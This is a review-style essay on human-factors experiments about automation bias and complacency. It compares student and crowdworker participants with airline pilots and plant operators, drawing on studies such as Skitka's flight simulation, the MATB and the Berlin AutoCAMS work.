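# Students and trained experts as participants in experiments on reliance on automation

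## What these experiments measure and what counts as expertise

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Autopilots, power plant alarm systems and software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram all qualify. Such systems are right most of the time, and the people who work with them have to catch the errors, which they sometimes fail to do. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for at least a day before the ship ran aground. People can also trust automation too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

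Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on reliance on automation since the early 1990s. Most of their participants have been university students, but the conclusions are applied to pilots, air traffic controllers, clinicians and plant operators. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) cited an experiment on 80 student volunteers as grounds for alarm about modern cockpit design. The inference may be correct, but an experiment on students alone cannot show that airline captains would also miss automation failures.

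### A typical experiment

The experiment behind that article, also described in Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, is a good example of the type. Eighty undergraduates, who took part for course credit, sat one at a time at a PC running a simplified flight simulation. Their main task was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick, which they had to do continuously. On a map, a square representing their aircraft moved slowly past coloured markers, and at each marker they had to press one of two buttons. They also had to watch gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button, or a reset button if three went red together.

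Half of the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel on the screen that announced events and recommended an action for each. The experimenters told this second group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the map and the gauges were always accurate. After instructions and ten minutes of practice, everyone did eight runs of a little over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all.

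The researchers made the aid fail on twelve of those events. On six it stayed silent, and on the other six it gave a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Since neither group got a prompt on the silent six, the difference between the groups measures how having an aid affects people's monitoring. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%.) The scoring was lenient, since an event counted as missed only if the student didn't respond at all, and pressing the wrong button counted as noticing it.

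The six false directions can't be used to compare students who had the aid with participants who didn't, because those without it received no directions. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. A few of those presses may have been ordinary slips, but slips alone could hardly produce so high a rate.

Over all 100 events, the aided group averaged more correct responses (88.67) than the unaided group (83.68). An aid can raise the total score and still cause errors that would rarely occur without it.

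### Errors, reliance and trust

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for letting an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. This results in omission and commission errors. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the aid did not signal it, as on Skitka's six silent events. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated task too little. Researchers infer it when people miss failures of the automation more often than they miss the same events under manual control.

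These terms overlap, and researchers use them differently. The same missed gauge reading can be classed as an omission error in a paper on automation bias and as a sign of complacency in another paper. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Under either label, a count of misses does not show why they happened. The student may never have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have seen it and waited for the aid to confirm it.

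Reliance, in the broad sense, means acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to it, without checking independently. This is mostly sensible when the aid is nearly always right, and it is not an error in itself. Parasuraman and Riley therefore use "misuse" for overreliance, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped. When an aid gives a yes-or-no answer about a target, such as a knife in a bag, experimenters can measure two rates. The compliance rate is how often a person answers "target present" when the aid does, and the no-alarm agreement rate is how often a person answers "no target" when the aid reports none. Some papers call the second rate "reliance", which is a much narrower sense of the word.

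Trust is harder to define. Lee and See define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Researchers measure this attitude with ratings. Others define trust as a behaviour, so that anyone who leaves the autopilot on counts as trusting it. Lee and See object that workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on also affect behaviour. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because there is too much else to do.

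Calibration is the match between how much people trust or follow an aid and how often it is right. Skitka's students were miscalibrated in opposite directions on the two measures. They estimated afterwards that the aid had announced about 81% of the events it should have announced, when the true figure was 94%, which suggests they trusted it too little. But judged by the gauge events they missed, they relied on it too much. A claim that experts trust automation more than students do, or less, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

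### Three kinds of experience

"Expert" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to three kinds of experience. Domain expertise is skill gained through training and work in the task's field, such as flying or reading mammograms. System experience is time spent using the particular aid, including any failures the person has already seen. Task practice is time spent on the experimental task, whatever the person's occupation.

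Domain expertise, system experience and task practice tend to grow together over a career, but a participant in a laboratory experiment can easily have one without the others. Many of the experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified cockpit simulation in which tracking, fuel management and gauge monitoring run at once. Experimenters can leave each task manual or automate it, according to NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)* page. An airline captain with twenty years' experience who volunteered for such a study would have a great deal of domain expertise, but no experience with the routine that monitors the MATB's gauges and no practice at the tasks. A psychology student in her third session would have more system experience and task practice than he does.

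It is also doubtful how much of the captain's domain expertise carries over to the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB). Comstock and Arnegard introduced the battery in a 1992 NASA report, *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, which lists "freedom to use non-pilot test subjects" among the battery's merits. *Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator*, by Novstrup, Tynan and colleagues (2024), describes a program that people operate with an ordinary keyboard and joystick. The captain knows how an engine temperature should behave in a climb, but the MATB's gauges do not model an engine. The task is simple enough for students to do, but that simplicity also means that pilots cannot use much of what they know.

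Airline pilots can also have long domain expertise but little experience with the system they are using. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, surveyed pilots at a US airline about automation complacency and grouped them by how long they had flown their current type of aircraft; 13.4% had flown it for less than a year. Some of them may well have been senior captains who had just changed fleets.

Participants' experience with automation in the laboratory differs from pilots' experience in the cockpit. The aid in Skitka's experiment went wrong twelve times in about 67 minutes, or once every five or six minutes. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) described cockpit computers as so reliable that a deviation was very improbable, and called watching for one a classic vigilance task, meaning long attention to something that rarely happens. Wickens and colleagues come closer to cockpit conditions by testing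 people at the first failure after the automation has repeatedly worked correctly, though no laboratory session can reproduce years of correct operation.

Students and captains also differ in ways that have nothing to do with expertise. Captains are older, airlines have selected them, and a mistake at work can kill them and their passengers, whereas a student who misses a gauge in an experiment loses nothing. If trust requires having something to lose, as it does in Lee and See's definition, some laboratory participants may never be in a situation that involves trust. A plain comparison of the two groups can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of skill.

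### How a student sample could mislead

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that both naive and expert participants show complacency and automation bias. Even if that is right, results from students could mislead about captains' level of error, the direction of an effect among captains, or how that effect changes with conditions such as workload. All the figures in this table are invented.

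| What differs | Invented comparison | Students | Captains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Failures missed per 100, without the aid → with it | 5 → 40 | 5 → 15 |
| Direction | Failures missed per 100 with the aid, old display → new display | 40 → 25 | 15 → 22 |
| Interaction | Extra misses per 100 due to the aid, light workload → heavy workload | 5 → 35 | 20 → 20 |

In the level example, the student experiment correctly shows that the aid harms monitoring but overstates the harm for captains, since the aid causes 35 extra misses per 100 for students and 10 for captains. The size of the harm matters to anyone deciding whether to install the aid, because they must weigh the misses it causes against the ones it prevents. The benefit may also differ between the groups. Skitka's unaided students responded correctly to only about 72 of the 88 events on which the aid would have been right, so it could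 have helped with the other 16 or so. Trained pilots doing the same job by hand might make fewer errors, which would leave fewer for the aid to prevent.

Student data are more dangerous when an effect runs in the opposite direction for experts. A new display might move the gauges next to the aid's messages. Students, who have no settled way of scanning the screen, would then see the gauges more often, but the new layout would disrupt captains' practised scan. An airline that bought the display based on the student data would make its crews perform worse.

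The interaction example is the easiest to overlook. Averaged over the two workloads, the aid adds 20 misses per 100 in both groups, so comparing only the averages would suggest that students are perfect stand-ins for captains. Yet lightening the workload would eliminate nearly all of the students' extra misses and none of the captains'. Workload could plausibly produce such a difference. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the first experimental demonstration of complacency, found that steady reliability hurt the detection of failures only when people also had other tasks to do. Tracking and fuel management may demand less of a pilot than of a student, in which case a pilot's monitoring would begin to suffer at a higher load.

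Each of these differences takes a larger experiment to detect than the one before. Researchers can detect a difference in level by giving both groups one task under one set of conditions. To detect a reversed direction, they must vary one factor in both groups, and to detect a different interaction, they must vary two factors at once, with enough people in every combination. Skitka's next experiment used 144 students to test twelve combinations of crew size, training and on-screen prompts, and few laboratories could recruit that many airline captains.

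### Two opposite expectations

A reasonable guess is that experts catch more failures because they know what normal operation looks like. A captain who has watched the fuel run down on thousands of flights may notice a wrong figure without searching for it, and well-practised flying leaves attention free for the instruments. Casner (2014) found that airline pilots who flew with automation had kept their instrument-scanning and aircraft-control skills reasonably well, which gives this guess some support.

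It is equally reasonable to guess that experts check less. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) blamed complacency on too much "experience, training and knowledge", which ought to prevent accidents, arguing that comfort with cockpit routine dulls alertness. That is a safety publication's assertion, not a measurement, but arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose that each check takes five seconds, an invented figure. Skitka's aid stayed silent on 6 events in 100, so a student who checked every event would spend about 83 seconds for each silent failure found. If a system failed once in 10,000 events, also an invented figure, checking every event would take nearly 14 hours per failure. Experts could therefore learn from experience to stop checking every event, without being lazy.

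The results from Casner's pilots also support this guess. The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking side of manual flying, which included recognising instrument failures, the skill on which the optimistic guess depends. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered from the task while the automation was on. This is only an association, and weaker pilots' thoughts may simply wander more.

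The two guesses concern different kinds of experience. Knowing what is normal is part of domain expertise, while the habit of not checking comes from system experience. A working captain has both, and their effects could cancel out, so that captains and students miss equally many failures for different reasons. A captain new to the MATB may bring little of either, because his knowledge does not apply to its gauges and he formed his habits on other machines, though a general habit of leaving things to automation could carry over. A tie between pilots and students on that task would not refute either guess.

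## Experiments on students: who took part and what they found

### Who takes part

Reviewers have counted the participants in parts of the research on automation, but apparently nobody has counted them across all of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers, selected from 729 search results, with experiments that measured whether people can tell good AI advice from bad and act on the difference. Twenty papers studied novices, and two studied people with experience of the field or of AI.

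These papers are a small and selective set. Most come from computing conferences, whereas experiments on doctors are more likely to appear in medical journals. "Novice" is also broader than "student", since it covers anyone without relevant training.

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) gives a larger count for a related topic, experiments on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification of it. At least 61.8% of the experiments used laypeople, mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay. Only 8.8% used domain experts. These percentages fit a total of 68 experiments, with 42 using laypeople and six using domain experts. Another 11 gave no information about their participants, but the reviewers presume they were also laypeople.

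The choice of participants is linked to the choice of task. Forty-seven of the 68 experiments used pictures that anyone can classify, such as everyday objects, and only eight used material that experts normally assess, such as medical images. Repeating the other experiments with radiologists would reveal little about expertise, because training in reading medical images doesn't help people recognise everyday objects.

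Zhou (2026) says in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* that researchers have studied aids that flag dangerous items in X-rayed luggage mainly through laboratory studies with students. The source for this claim dates from 2011, but Zhou's own experiment also used students. The 21 participants were graduate students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who practised on ten images before they started.

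### Why students, and where crowdworkers have replaced them

Students are numerous and cost little to recruit. For one experiment, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology paid 88 engineering students €70 each to come in on three days, a total of €6,160. Running the same experiment with pilots would require an airline to take 88 of them off its roster for three days.

Students also start with equally little experience of the system. None of the Berlin students knew the simulated plant beforehand, so the researchers controlled all of their experience with it. They could let half of them see the aid fail and make sure that the other half never did. Pilots have flown different aircraft for different numbers of hours and have seen different things go wrong, which adds noise to a comparison that an experimenter can't remove.

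In studies of AI advice, online crowdworkers have largely replaced students. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on overreliance in which people chose ingredients to replace in a meal, recruited 260 Mechanical Turk workers and paid them $2.50 each for about 15 minutes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used 46 British residents from Prolific, a similar website, who rated their own medical expertise at an average of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students still take part in some studies. All 207 participants in the three studies of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) came from university mailing lists and had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

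The average age was about 37 in both crowdworker samples and 24 to 28 in the three student samples. Using crowdworkers therefore partly answers the objection that students are too young to stand in for working professionals, but crowdworkers lack domain expertise just as students do.

Carelessness is a particular problem with crowdworkers. *To Trust or to Think* dropped 49 of its 260 participants for repeatedly choosing to replace an ingredient that was not on the plate. Absurd answers like these are easy to spot, but careless participants who accept whatever the AI suggests are harder to detect because their behavior looks the same as overreliance. The stakes are also low. Participants in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* expected a bonus of up to 50p for accuracy, and everyone received it regardless of performance.

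### Missed failures on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The founding experiment on complacency used the MATB. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) automated only the gauge monitoring and left tracking and fuel management to the participants, who were not pilots. The automation dealt with most gauge faults, and participants had to notice and deal with the rest. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

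Participants caught 33% of the failures when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught about 97% in both conditions. The faults were therefore not hard to see, and the low detection rate must have come from how people divided their attention when they had other tasks.

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) may have failed to find complacency because their participants had only one task. They gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft, and found no reliable evidence that people with the aid did worse when it failed. People with only one task also did well on the MATB.

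The automation failed often in the 1993 experiment, as it does in most laboratory studies. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real working conditions by having it fail only once. About half of the participants who had several tasks to do missed the failure. This kind of experiment needs many participants because each one contributes a single hit or miss, whereas Skitka got six omission scores from each student. That alone would make it hard to run with airline captains.

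Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, repeated the comparison of constant and variable reliability with 80 non-pilots aged 19 to 25 at a university in Varanasi, India. The automation handled 87.5% of the gauge faults in every ten-minute block in the constant condition, and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% in the variable condition. Participants caught 41% of the failures under constant reliability and 59% under variable reliability. The difference was in the same direction as in 1993 but much smaller (18 percentage points instead of 49). Detection under constant reliability also got worse over the hour of testing.

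There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The variable automation failed on about 28% of faults on average, compared with 12.5% for the constant automation, so people in the variable condition met more than twice as many failures. The greater number of failures, rather than the variation, may have kept them alert. Singh and colleagues also told all participants to attend only to tracking and fuel management, but to reset the gauges if the automation failed. Participants may therefore have missed some failures more because they were following instructions than because they were complacent.

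A later experiment from the same university, by Singh, Tiwari and Singh in 2009, tested 120 non-pilots with automation of low, moderate and high reliability. High constant reliability again increased complacency. The basic pattern has therefore appeared in several samples of people without flying experience, in two countries, although Indramani Singh worked on all three experiments.

### Why Skitka's students made errors

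The MATB experiments studied failures to notice problems. Skitka's students used an aid that also gave wrong directions, and they made both omission and commission errors. Skitka collected some evidence on why they made these errors.

Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between students with and without the aid. If those with it had made a sensible trade, leaving the gauges to the aid so that they could concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked better. They also found the session no easier and reported putting in just as much effort.

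Students who agreed in a questionnaire afterwards that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Captains might well differ from students here, because a captain is answerable for the aircraft whatever the automation does.

Students who thought that the aid failed more often also made fewer errors. (One sentence in Skitka's text states the reverse, but the correlations are negative.) Suspicion may have protected these students from errors, but good monitoring could also have caused the suspicion. The students gave their estimates after the session, when those who had caught the aid's failures would have known about more of them.

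### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated life-support system

Skitka's students had ten minutes of practice on a task with simple rules, while the Berlin researchers trained theirs for hours on a task closer to control-room work. The Berlin simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft's life-support system, which runs by itself until a fault, such as a blocked valve or broken sensor, sets off an alarm. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the faulty part by hand for the minute the repair takes. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

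An automated aid proposes a diagnosis for each fault. The operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then stays visible for ten seconds. Researchers can therefore see from the log of clicks which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis, whereas Skitka could only infer that a student had not checked.

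Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students, tested their knowledge of the faults, and brought them back on another day. Forty-two worked with an aid and 14 without. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly over about two hours and got the next one wrong.

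Eighteen of the 42 students ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The two groups had the same training, and the researchers assigned students to them at random, so the aid must have caused most of these errors.

The aid came in three versions. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of what to do, and the third, the most automated, carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed. Six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis with the first version, seven of 14 with the second and five of 14 with the third. These numbers are too small to show that the degree of automation makes no difference to how many students follow a wrong diagnosis. For the most complicated faults, though, students with the most automated aid completed fewer of the steps needed to confirm a diagnosis.

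As in Skitka's experiment, the aid was useful overall. Students with the aid diagnosed close to 100% of the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. Even in the block of seven faults that included the aid's wrong diagnosis, this works out at roughly 6.6 correct diagnoses per student with the aid and 6.4 without it.

### Looking without seeing

The click logs showed that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed the aid went through the readings at their usual speed.

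Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. The students might instead have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid, and their clicks alone can't show which happened. In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported an experiment in *Misuse of automation* that could distinguish the two. They stopped the simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven of 88 students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them seem to have had little or no awareness of what was on the screen. At most one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

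(The second experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper appears to be this same experiment, since the number of students, the split between men and women and the design all match. It should not count as a replication.)

This is relevant to the guess that captains catch more failures because they know what normal operation looks like. The Berlin students also had the knowledge they needed, since they had passed a test on it and nearly all of those without an aid diagnosed the fault. If people go wrong because they have stopped processing what they look at, more knowledge may not help them. It could still help if it made an odd reading stand out at a glance, as it may for someone who has seen thousands of normal ones. These experiments can't test that possibility, because a few hours of training can't make odd readings stand out in this way.

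Participants sometimes follow a wrong diagnosis mainly because they skip relevant readings, rather than because they look at them without taking them in. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran an earlier version of the task with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. About 80% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant readings. On the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened about half of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the error opened 89%.

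### Practice, warnings and failures met in training

Trained staff have had far more practice than any student. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of practice on students by giving half of them 30 minutes of training with the automated MATB and the other half 60 minutes. The groups caught 49% and 51% of the failures, respectively, but the longer training made students respond faster and manage fuel better.

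With 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Based on the published test statistic, the true difference could plausibly range from about 8 percentage points in favour of the shorter training to 11 in favour of the longer. A large benefit looks unlikely. But the automation failed in every ten-minute block of the test, so both groups soon had plenty of evidence that it was fallible, and an extra half-hour of training could add little. We can infer even less from this result about the effect of a pilot's thousands of hours of experience.

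Seeing the aid fail has a clearer effect than practice. Before the main test, Bahner and colleagues let half of their students experience two faults that the aid did not report, and only told the other half that this could happen. The first time the aid did not report a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been told about such failures missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. By the second unreported fault, the difference had almost gone (22% against 18%), apparently because the students who had only been told had learned from experiencing the first.

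Experience of missing alarms led the students to check the system more often when no alarm was on, but not to check the diagnoses more carefully. When the last fault in the test came with a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, at about the same rate in both groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their group in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often between alarms.

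Reichenbach and colleagues tested how seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis affects students' later reliance on it. The aid gave half of their 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all 88 one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had. The early failure also made students check a little more throughout the session. Those who saw it opened 97% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92%.

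The same experiment varied how long the aid worked correctly before the final failure. If a run of correct diagnoses teaches people to stop checking, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Among the students with no earlier failure, three of 22 followed it after 20 correct diagnoses and six of 22 after five. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that experts learn to stop checking over years of correct operation, but it doesn't refute it either, because 20 diagnoses over two hours is very little experience by comparison.

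Instructions alone can make students less likely to follow an aid's wrong directions. In her second experiment, Skitka compared three sets of instructions. Students who were told that they could verify the aid's directions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify every direction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, which also learned that people tend to rely on aids too much and what omission and commission errors are, followed 2.59. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each direction on the screen or having a second student in the crew.

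These experiments suggest that the kind of experience a person has matters more than the amount. Two captains with the same number of hours could monitor an autopilot differently if only one of them had seen it fail. The experiments also suggest that learning about one kind of failure may not protect people against another. Anyone comparing experts with students would therefore want to know which failures the experts had seen, which can't be learned from their years of service.

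### From students to trained staff

Student experiments are good at establishing causes. The 42 participants who had an aid and the 14 who did not were all engineering students, so the peculiarities of engineering students can't by themselves explain why so many more of the 42 got the fault wrong. The aid made capable people, whom the researchers had trained and warned, misdiagnose a fault they could otherwise have diagnosed. That is a good reason to look for the same effect in control rooms.

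The rates are another matter. They are not even stable among engineering students in Berlin, working on versions of one simulation:

| Experiment | Students with an aid | Earlier failures of the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | Two silent failures in the test, plus two in training for half of the students | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | None | 43% |
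| Reichenbach and colleagues | 44 | None | 20% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 44 | One wrong diagnosis | 5% |

Chance accounts for some of this spread. In one of Manzey and colleagues' groups and one of Reichenbach and colleagues', students used the same kind of aid and saw a similar number of correct diagnoses (18 and 20) before the wrong one. Five of 14 students in the first group followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with three of 22 in the second. Samples this small could easily produce that difference, but chance can't explain the gap between 74% and 20%. Preparation may explain part of it, because Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute practical test on a separate day. The versions of the task also differed in other ways, so it isn't possible to tell how much the test contributed.

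This makes it impossible to compare experts with students using rates from different experiments. For example, if 30% of plant operators followed a wrong diagnosis in a new simulator study, they would look much better than the students in the 2008 experiment and somewhat worse than those in the 2010 one.

The right amount of reliance depends on how good a person is without the aid, as Zhou's experiment on luggage screening illustrates. Zhou measured sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone tells bags with a forbidden item from bags without one, regardless of any tendency to say yes or no. With an aid that was right 70% of the time and said only "Danger" or "Safe", the students' sensitivity was about 70% higher than the aid's own. When the aid was right 90% of the time, their sensitivity was only about 11% higher. When a 90% reliable aid gave graded messages, such as "Warning" or "Possible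 safe", the students' d′ was 1.87, against 2.56 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

With six students at each level of reliability, the exact figures deserve little weight. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, and that person may have been using it badly. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. A professional screener who finds more knives unaided than a student does has more to add to the aid's answer, and so should overrule a 90% reliable aid more often. If professionals in an experiment agreed with the aid less than students did, they might distrust it, or they might be right to disagree more often.

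Robert Peterson (2001), in *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research*, compared students with other adults on 65 behavioural and psychological relationships, using results from 30 meta-analyses. The effects often differed in size between the two groups, and some differed in direction. Peterson found no pattern in the differences, so a researcher who has only the student result can't tell which way to adjust it for other adults.

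In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) raised a different worry, that psychologists generalise about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are often unusual. This may be the smaller problem for research on complacency, because the effect of constant reliability appeared in Varanasi as well as in the United States. But the participants in Varanasi were still young people with no pilot training. Peterson's comparison has a similar gap, because most of the other adults in it were not experts at the task.

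## Experiments on working pilots and plant operators

The most direct way to test whether professionals over-rely on aids is to simulate their workplace and make the aid go wrong. Researchers have done this since the early 1990s, mostly with airline pilots. The samples are small, often 30 people or fewer, and the tasks differ too much to pool the error rates. But participants can use their professional knowledge, which pilots mostly cannot do on the MATB.

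### The wrong engine

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied how crews chose which engine to shut down in a simulated emergency. Some crews had a paper checklist and others had one of two electronic checklists. The fire indications and the electronic checklist pointed to shutting down one engine, but the engine instruments showed that it was recovering and that the other was more badly damaged. With the electronic checklist, 75% of crews shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with the paper checklist.

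The problem was evidently hard even without an aid, since a quarter of the paper group also got it wrong. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because percentages of 75 and 25 could come from just three crews out of four and one out of four. If the groups were that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time.

The researchers also compared crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist. They concluded that making the procedure more automatic in either way discourages crews from gathering information. This gives some reason to doubt that expertise protects people. Airlines train pilots to perform some emergency drills from memory, and a well-learned drill can replace looking at the instruments, much as an automated aid can.

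### Poor routes and wrong advice about ice

An aid can also give bad advice because its designers did not foresee the situation, a problem that Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) call "brittleness" in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They had 30 pilots replan flights around bad weather, each using one of three versions of a planning program. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, the pilot could also set limits, such as how much turbulence to accept, and ask the computer for a route that met them. The most automated version proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

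The program did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast, so it sometimes proposed a route that a cautious pilot would avoid. Pilots who received such a proposal were more likely to choose the poor route than those who had to sketch their own. In a 1997 paper on the same program, Smith, McCoy and Layton reported that a poor recommendation given early increased inappropriate choices by 30% compared with a version that made no recommendations.

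These choices are harder to classify than pressing a button when a gauge shows that doing so is wrong, because no instrument showed that the proposed route was wrong, and a pilot could defend it. The aid seems to have influenced how the pilots judged the alternatives, or how many they considered. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports an identical experiment on 27 airline dispatchers, the staff on the ground who plan routes. It examined when the computer's suggestions changed the dispatchers' planning, and whether for better or worse.

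Sarter and Schroeder (2001) measured the harm from bad advice more precisely, in an experiment on icing. Ice on the wings or the tail can cause a stall, in which the airflow no longer provides enough lift or control. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tail stall by doing roughly the opposite. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display telling them what to do.

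Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Correct advice reduced this to 18%, and wrong advice raised it to 89%.

The aid therefore prevented 12 stalls per 100 encounters when it was right, and caused 59 more when it was wrong. On these figures, an aid would have to be right at least 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused. (This assumes that pilots would follow a more reliable aid in the same way, but they might well follow it more readily, which would make its rare errors costlier.)

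Wrong advice did more harm when it came as a command and when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. The effect of familiarity supports the hypothesis that domain expertise helps people catch an aid's errors. Each pilot faced both familiar and unfamiliar icing, so differences in age or motivation between pilots can't explain the effect.

The size of these effects is less certain. McGuirl and Sarter tested the same kind of aid in 2006 and only partly replicated the earlier results. Their participants were 30 flight instructors, who each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence in its current diagnosis. Those with the updated estimate had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. So information about when an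 aid is likely to be wrong can reduce professionals' errors in using it.

### Missed failures and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on professionals. Twenty-five airline pilots who were used to cockpits with computer displays flew simulated trips in which the automation sometimes failed without alerting them. For example, the system loaded a new altitude or radio frequency incorrectly, which pilots could discover only by checking the displays. Omission errors, in which pilots missed such a failure, reached 55%.

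This experiment had no group of pilots who did the same work without automation, so it can't show how many of the errors the automation caused. Some pilots might have missed a wrong radio frequency even if they had set it by hand.

The pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire. The message appeared on the screen without the other signs that should accompany a fire. Every pilot shut down the engine. The pilots themselves said that a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire.

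Afterwards, 67% of them recalled at least one confirming sign that had not been there. They may have assumed during the emergency that the usual signs were present, or filled them in later when they explained their decision. Either way, their memories were not a reliable record of what they had checked. The Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in could also have said sincerely that they had looked. If an airline asks its crews whether they verify warnings, they may therefore answer honestly but incorrectly.

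The researchers also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This had no significant effect on errors. But in a later analysis, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Feeling responsible may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible.

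Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that imposing accountability did help students, who made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A plausible explanation for the difference is that airline pilots already answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter can add little. If so, this remedy works on students but not on professionals. However, the two experiments used different tasks and samples, and the study of pilots was small enough that it could have missed a moderate benefit.

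Students and pilots gave more similar results when a second person was added. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots alone and in pairs, and found that a second pilot did not reduce errors. A second student had not reduced them in Skitka's experiment either. Airlines rely on two pilots to catch each other's mistakes, but a second pilot provides little protection against automation failures if both pilots leave the checking to the automation.

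### Why 100% and 65% are not comparable

Every pilot followed the false fire warning, while students followed about 65% of the wrong directions in Skitka's experiment. The first figure is a share of pilots and the second is a share of directions, so comparing them doesn't show that professionals are more prone to commission errors than students.

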